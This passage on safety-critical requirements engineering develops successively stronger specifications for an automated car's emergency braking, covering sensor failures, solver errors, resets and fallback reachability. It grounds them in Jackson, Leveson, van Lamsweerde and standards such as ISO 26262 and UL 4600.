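Whether a fallback action is safe depends on the situation. The machine must be able to complete the action in the time left, and it needs information to choose the action and carry it out. Some fallbacks require far more information than others.

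| Fallback | When it is safe | What the machine needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A press applies its brake | Almost always, if it stops before a hand can reach the moving parts | Nothing |
| A car brakes in its lane | If traffic behind can stop and the car isn't blocking anyone who urgently needs to pass | Little in order to brake, but a lot to tell whether stopping there is safe |
| A car pulls over | If there is free space and nobody is in the way or under the car | Its own position, the edge of the road and the position of everyone nearby |
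| An aircraft keeps flying | If it still has enough control and power | Its speed, height and orientation |

Pulling over leaves a car in a better place than stopping in its lane, but it relies more on perception, which may have just failed. When there is reason to doubt the car's perception, as after an unexplained collision, stopping in the lane may be safer. A similar dependence is the main weakness of fallbacks in the Simplex design, where the decision module needs accurate information about the plant's state to choose correctly.

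Designers can reduce the problem by giving the fallback its own source of information. Volvo's emergency brake had a separate radar and camera, and it didn't use the classifications that Uber's software got wrong. The wheel-slip check in the Cruise taxi didn't depend on recognising a pedestrian. But separate systems need a rule for which one controls the brakes when their commands conflict. Uber had no such rule, so it switched Volvo's system off.

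## Writing a safety specification that covers the model's failure

Before the Tempe crash, engineers could have written a rule for conflicting brake commands, such as "the brakes follow the harder command". The two radars might still have interfered, but the rule would have removed one of Uber's reasons for switching off Volvo's system. Engineers can write many rules like this before a machine exists, if they have a method for finding the situations that need one.

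### Lifts and handbrakes

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, argues that a requirement describes the environment rather than the machine. Zave, who developed this approach with him, writes that for requirements the environment is "the only thing". People who press a lift button want the lift to come to their floor, but the machine is connected only to the motor switch, the buttons and some sensors. It has to rely on facts about the equipment, such as these two:

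- A floor's sensor is on while the lift is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor switches off while the lift is rising, the lift halts after a further 8 inches.

Suppose a rising lift slides 8 inches after its motor is switched off, and a sensor comes on when the lift is 8.25 inches below the floor. From these facts an engineer can derive an instruction to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, so that the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. The programmer can implement this instruction without knowing anything about lifts. But if a worn lift slides 12 inches instead of 8, it stops almost 4 inches too high, even though the program has done what it should.

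For Jackson, the requirement must follow from the listed facts and the specification alone. If an engineer needs another fact to complete the derivation, the list was missing an assumption. Attempting the derivation can also show that no machine could meet the requirement. Jackson's example is a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't tell passengers apart, so the customer has to buy more equipment or drop the requirement.

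The facts also have to be true once the machine is in use, and the machine may change them. Jackson mentions that traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict. For example, drivers who trust automatic brakes might follow the car in front more closely.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* shows how a derivation can go wrong, using the example of a car's automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to start. No sensor can measure what a driver wants, so the engineer assumes that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, and that the engine speeds up only when someone presses it. From these assumptions, the engineer derives the specification that the handbrake releases when the engine speeds up. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the handbrake may release by itself.

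Van Lamsweerde recommends negating each assumption and looking for conditions that would make the negation true. Here the negation is "the engine speeds up although nobody has pressed the accelerator", and an engineer who asks what could cause this may think of the air conditioning. The method still depends on somebody knowing about a part of the car that seems unrelated to handbrakes.

The braking car's original rule is also about the world, but it lacks assumptions:

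> **Version 1.** The car never hits the obstacle.

With assumptions that engineers can test, it becomes:

> **Version 2.** The car never hits the obstacle if it travels at no more than 20 m/s, the obstacle is stationary and comes into view at least 30 m ahead, and the brakes slow the car by at least 7 m/s², starting no more than 0.07 seconds after the obstacle comes into view.

One specification that meets version 2 is to command full braking whenever the measured distance is at most *v*²/14 + 0.07*v*. At 20 m/s the threshold is 28.6 + 1.4, or 30 m.

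When the lorry comes into view at 20 m, version 1 forbids everything the car can do, while version 2 permits all of it because one of its conditions is false. A programmer therefore can't use either version to choose a brake command.

### When the controller has the wrong distance

Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person or a program, chooses its actions using a process model, a description of the plant's current state. In the braking car, the process model is a few variables, such as the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed. Accidents can happen when the process model differs from the real state. The model may have been wrong from the start, or the feedback that updates it may be incorrect, missing or late.

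At Warsaw, the computers had not detected that the aircraft had landed. In San Francisco, the Cruise taxi's software had recorded a side impact but no pedestrian.

In Leveson's account, a wrong process model can cause an accident, as can a wrong algorithm or a broken actuator. Version 2 doesn't cover a wrong process model, because it refers only to the true distance to the lorry, while the program has only a stored number. If that number is 60 m when the lorry is 20 m away, the program won't brake, so the specification also needs clauses for wrong or missing readings.

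### An output for every input

*Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) gives a test for missing cases. If a requirement applies when an input is greater than 5, the specification also needs a response for when it is 5 or less, and another for when no input arrives. The test depends on the assumptions engineers have written down. If the specification includes no limit on how often readings arrive, the test won't reveal that nobody has planned for too many. An Australian bank reportedly lost a great deal of money because of this kind of omission. When its central computer was overloaded, its cash machines paid out whether or not customers had the money.

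Clauses about missing inputs need a starting time. "If no reading arrives for 10 seconds, sound the alarm" is incomplete because it doesn't specify when the 10 seconds begin. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems* includes a checklist by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues that also covers how long a reading remains valid, so that a controller doesn't act on old data.

For the car, one quantity, the clear distance *c*, can cover most of these cases. It is the distance in the last accepted reading minus the distance the car has travelled since the radar took that reading.

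> **Version 3.** In every cycle, the machine updates *c* as in the table below, and commands full braking whenever *c* is at most *v*²/14 + 0.07*v*.

| What arrives | What happens to *c* |
|---|---|
| One reading within the radar's range | It takes the new value, corrected for the reading's age |
| No reading, or an impossible one such as −3 m | It keeps shrinking as the car moves |
| Several readings at once | It takes the shortest |
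| A reading more than 10 m longer than *c* | It keeps shrinking until three such readings in a row agree |
| The first cycle after a start | It is zero until the first valid reading |

If the radar fails when *c* is 60 m, a car at 20 m/s starts braking fully about 1.5 seconds later, after travelling 30 m. Version 2 permits the program to keep driving using the old value of 60 m. Version 3 still assumes that nothing enters the stretch of road that the radar last measured as clear.

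The table treats short and long readings differently on purpose. When the lorry backs out, the reading may drop from 200 m to 20 m within one cycle. A programmer might make the software reject such a jump as impossible, but then the car wouldn't brake. Jaffe and Leveson describe a similar mistake, in which the hole in the ozone layer went undetected for six years because a program discarded extreme values as errors.

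Covering the model's failure causes some unnecessary braking and makes the specification longer. If each of three inputs can be valid, impossible, missing, late or too frequent, the specification has 125 combinations to cover. Jaffe and Leveson accept that full completeness isn't worth the effort for many applications, but for a brake controller it usually is.

### Assumptions that can hold together

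A proof from contradictory assumptions is worthless, and van Lamsweerde makes consistency part of the definition of a valid argument. Besides the formal checks, engineers can write down one concrete situation for each clause and calculate whether it could happen. For example, the situation "lorry at 20 m, speed 20 m/s, dry road" is enough to show that no car with these brakes can obey the clause "slow at 10 m/s²".

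Jackson's approach prevents this mistake. He requires engineers to show that a machine can meet its specification without relying on facts about the environment. A specification can therefore require the machine to command full braking, which it controls, but not to slow the vehicle at 10 m/s², which also depends on the brakes and the road.

Examples can't cover every combination of clauses, so a safety-critical specification also needs an automatic check. The main drawback is that engineers must first translate the requirements into a form that a tool can read, which took substantial effort at Bosch.

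### The least bad outcome

Parnas and Madey suggested adding weaker requirements for when a device breaks, with the software having to satisfy all the requirements together. The same idea works when nothing has broken but the lorry is too close. At 20 m, the engineer can set a limit on impact speed instead of dropping the requirement.

> **Version 4.** If a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance *d*, the car hits it at a speed of no more than √(*v*² − 14(*d* − 0.07*v*)). If the number under the root is zero or less, the car doesn't hit it.

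The formula gives the impact speed when the brakes are as weak and as late as version 2 allows. For a car at 20 m/s, the limit is zero at 30 m, 8.3 m/s at 25 m and 11.8 m/s at 20 m. Engineers can prove that full braking meets this limit at every distance, so the requirement now always applies.

The next table shows which versions permit each command when the lorry is 20 m away. The impact speeds are for a dry road and brakes that respond at once.

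| Braking | Impact speed | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m/s | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Half | 15.5 m/s | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Full | 8.9 m/s | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

Version 4 also permits braking at 7 m/s² on a road where 8 is possible, since the car would then hit the lorry at about 11 m/s. To rule this out, the engineer can require the machine to choose the available command with the lowest impact speed. This ranking settles the conflict with the clause that limits braking to half when another car follows closely. That clause now applies only when it doesn't raise the impact speed.

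The ranking also avoids a fault in Uber's procedure, which applied the maximum braking its limits allowed only when that could still prevent the collision. The machine in version 4 doesn't need to determine whether the crash is avoidable, because a lower speed is better either way.

### Solver failures, missed deadlines and resets

All the versions so far assume that the program produces a command. When it doesn't, the output depends on a default that the engineers may never have chosen, so the specification should state the output for each such case.

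> **Version 5.** If the solver reports an error or misses its deadline, the brakes keep the previous command for one cycle. If this happens twice in a row, a separate timer circuit applies full braking. During a reset, the circuit board holds the brake signal at full braking.

The first sentence allows a single late answer, because braking hard each time would make the car dangerous to follow. It adds 50 milliseconds to the longest possible delay, so 0.07 becomes 0.12 in the earlier formulas. This only slightly lowers the maximum speed at which the car can stop within 30 m, from 20 m/s to 19.7 m/s. The second sentence could be harder to adopt, because some control systems have blackouts of more than ten cycles, and each of those would cause an emergency stop under version 5. The engineers of those systems would first have to reduce the processor's load.

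The reset clause is about hardware because the program isn't running during a reset. On a dry road, a one-second restart would slow the car from 20 to 12 m/s, which is unpleasant, and risky if someone is close behind. Some processors give a warning before they lose power. Jaffe and Leveson use the example of a warning at least 30 milliseconds ahead, and say the specification should include a response to the warning. The program could use that time to send a last brake command.

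The specification also has to cover what data the program keeps when it restarts. In an accident that Jaffe and Leveson describe, staff took a computer off-line to change its software while it was counting the turns of a pump that fed a chemical reactor. When the computer came back, it continued from the old count, and the pump overfilled the reactor. Version 3 therefore sets *c* to zero at every start. Without that clause, a car that restarts after a second could still have a clear distance 10 or 20 m too long.

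### How soon a false assumption shows

For each assumption, the specification should state how someone would find out that it is false, and when.

| Assumption | Evidence that it is false | How soon | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar sends a reading every cycle | No new reading | 0.05 seconds | The clear distance shrinks |
| Obstacles come into view at least 30 m ahead | A first reading below 30 m | 0.05 seconds | Full braking, and a record for the engineers |
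| The brakes slow the car by at least 7 m/s² | Its speed falls too slowly | 0.15 seconds after full braking begins | A lower speed limit from then on |
| The car still has tyres of the tested type | None while driving | At the next service | A mechanic replaces them |

> **Version 6.** The machine makes the first three checks in every cycle in which they apply, and responds as in the table.

The figure in the third row is for a wet road that allows braking at 5 m/s². Each cycle, the speed drops by 0.1 m/s less than predicted, so a monitor that tolerates a difference of 0.2 m/s raises the alarm after three cycles. Writing down this time shows that the alarm comes too late for the stop in progress. The engineer can then assume 5 m/s² throughout and accept a lower speed, or accept the risk of a crash when the road is wet.

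The last row matters because assumptions can become false over time. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands while operators were warming it with ethylbenzene to restart it after maintenance. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst inside. Leveson reports that scientists had originally shown this, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Similar incidents had already happened at other Shell plants. She recommends using changes like this as warning signs, so someone has to keep checking the list for as long as the plant runs.

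Reusing software can also make an assumption false. Jaffe and Leveson mention American air traffic control software that British controllers installed. Its designers hadn't considered zero longitude, so the computer folded its map of Britain in two at Greenwich.

### Reaching the fallback from every state

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that an aircraft with run-time monitors must have, at every operating point of the main controller, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid the aircraft from operating there.

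Full braking can stop a car in a dangerous place, even though it seems to be available in every state. Suppose the road crosses a railway, the crossing is 10 m long and the car is 5 m long. A car travelling at 20 m/s stops on the crossing if it starts braking fully anywhere within a particular 15 m stretch of road. The car covers this stretch in 0.75 seconds, and under version 5 a reset during that time would leave it on the tracks.

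> **Version 7.** Near a railway crossing, the fallback brakes at once if the car would stop before the tracks. Otherwise it waits until the car would stop beyond them, but for no more than 0.75 seconds.

This version requires a second computer and a map, so that the fallback can locate the crossing and keep working while the main computer resets. Slowing down before crossings is cheaper and shortens the stopping distance, but the car takes longer to cross. The engineer could also accept the risk, since the main computer would have to fail within a particular 0.75 seconds. That is reasonable if resets are rare and trains are infrequent, but the engineer should put the decision in writing.

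### What the standards require

Current standards contain parts of these rules, though no single standard covers all of them.

ISO 26262 is the main standard for electronics in cars. Its second edition, from 2018, is still current, and HORIBA MIRA's *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025) gives late 2027 as the likely date for the third. The standard covers hazards from malfunctioning systems. Its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines the time between a fault and its detection, which corresponds to the third column of the table for version 6. It also defines emergency operation, a time-limited mode for when a system can't reach a safe state at once. The 0.75 seconds in version 7 is a limit of this kind.

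ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), which covers early design, excludes a system's normal performance, so it addresses a solver that crashes but not a lorry that appears at 20 m while everything in the car is working. ISO 21448 (2022) fills this gap by covering hazards that arise because the intended design isn't good enough for the situation.

ISO 26262 requires engineers to rate hazards, but for a different purpose from version 4. The rating determines how strict the development process must be, not how hard the car brakes when a crash is unavoidable.

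UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), the standard relies on a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is safe for a particular use) and prescribes the topics the argument must address. A manufacturer could use the seven versions as part of such an argument.

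The closest match is an aviation standard, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Written mainly for drones, it describes how to apply run-time assurance to a function that nobody can certify in the usual way. Designers decide in advance what the bounds for safe behaviour are, or how they will change during operation, and any violation counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. A separate component checks untrusted data before the monitor uses them, partly by comparing independent measurements with known models of behaviour. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers must develop the monitor and the fallback as rigorously as the main function would have required. The standard doesn't cover integrating hardware and software, so engineers must separately address matters such as the voltage on a brake cable during a reset.

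Engineers can follow a standard without thinking about these questions. HORIBA MIRA, an automotive engineering firm, complains of "tick box" attitudes to ISO 26262, which sets out what engineers should do but not necessarily how to do it.

### Who decides which harm is worse

Version 4 ranks outcomes by impact speed, and people may disagree about whether that is the right measure. The passengers, the lorry driver and the people in the car behind have different interests, and a manufacturer may not want to put a choice between them in writing.

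The disagreement is sometimes smaller than it appears. Suppose the lorry is 20 m ahead and doesn't move when hit, and another car follows 10 m behind at 20 m/s with a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react. The first car stops at the lorry whether it brakes fully or by half. The second car reaches it after 1.5 seconds, just as its driver starts to brake, so it is still travelling at 20 m/s. Braking by half would therefore make the first collision worse for the people in the first car without making the second collision any less severe.

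The choice is much harder for a car that can also steer, since it might avoid the lorry by hitting a cyclist. Calculating speeds can't settle that choice. If the specification leaves out the ranking, the program will still send some command, which might depend on a penalty weight that a programmer picked to make the solver run smoothly. Regulators and the public can at least object to a written ranking. Engineers can also limit the ranking to comparisons that few people dispute, such as preferring a slower impact with the same obstacle, and pass the rest to whoever has the authority to decide.

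### Clauses that cause accidents

A more practical objection is that every added clause can be wrong. At the Moerdijk plant, an automatic system closed the route to the flare, which burned off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. This also trapped the gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the relief devices could no longer control it. Leveson stresses that the protective equipment worked as designed. Uber's one-second delay and Ariane 5's shutdown rule were also safety measures.

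Clauses can also conflict, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of clauses. Ten clauses form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Someone has to check each pair, and a conflict may involve three or more clauses.

A long list can also omit the important case. Leveson describes an experienced team that analysed part of a fertiliser plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The team still missed a requirement about a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

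These are good reasons to have few responses, each covering many causes. *Beyond Normal Accidents* points out that engineers can often limit the consequences of an accident without a complete list of its causes, and gives the example of a sinking ship, where lifeboats are useful whatever made the hole. In the car, the shrinking clear distance works the same way whether the radar has lost power, iced over or sent nonsense. Version 7, by contrast, covers one rare situation, needs extra equipment and may delay the brakes when they should act at once, for example if the map shows a crossing that no longer exists. An engineer who has time to test only some of the versions thoroughly should leave that one out and have the car slow down before crossings.
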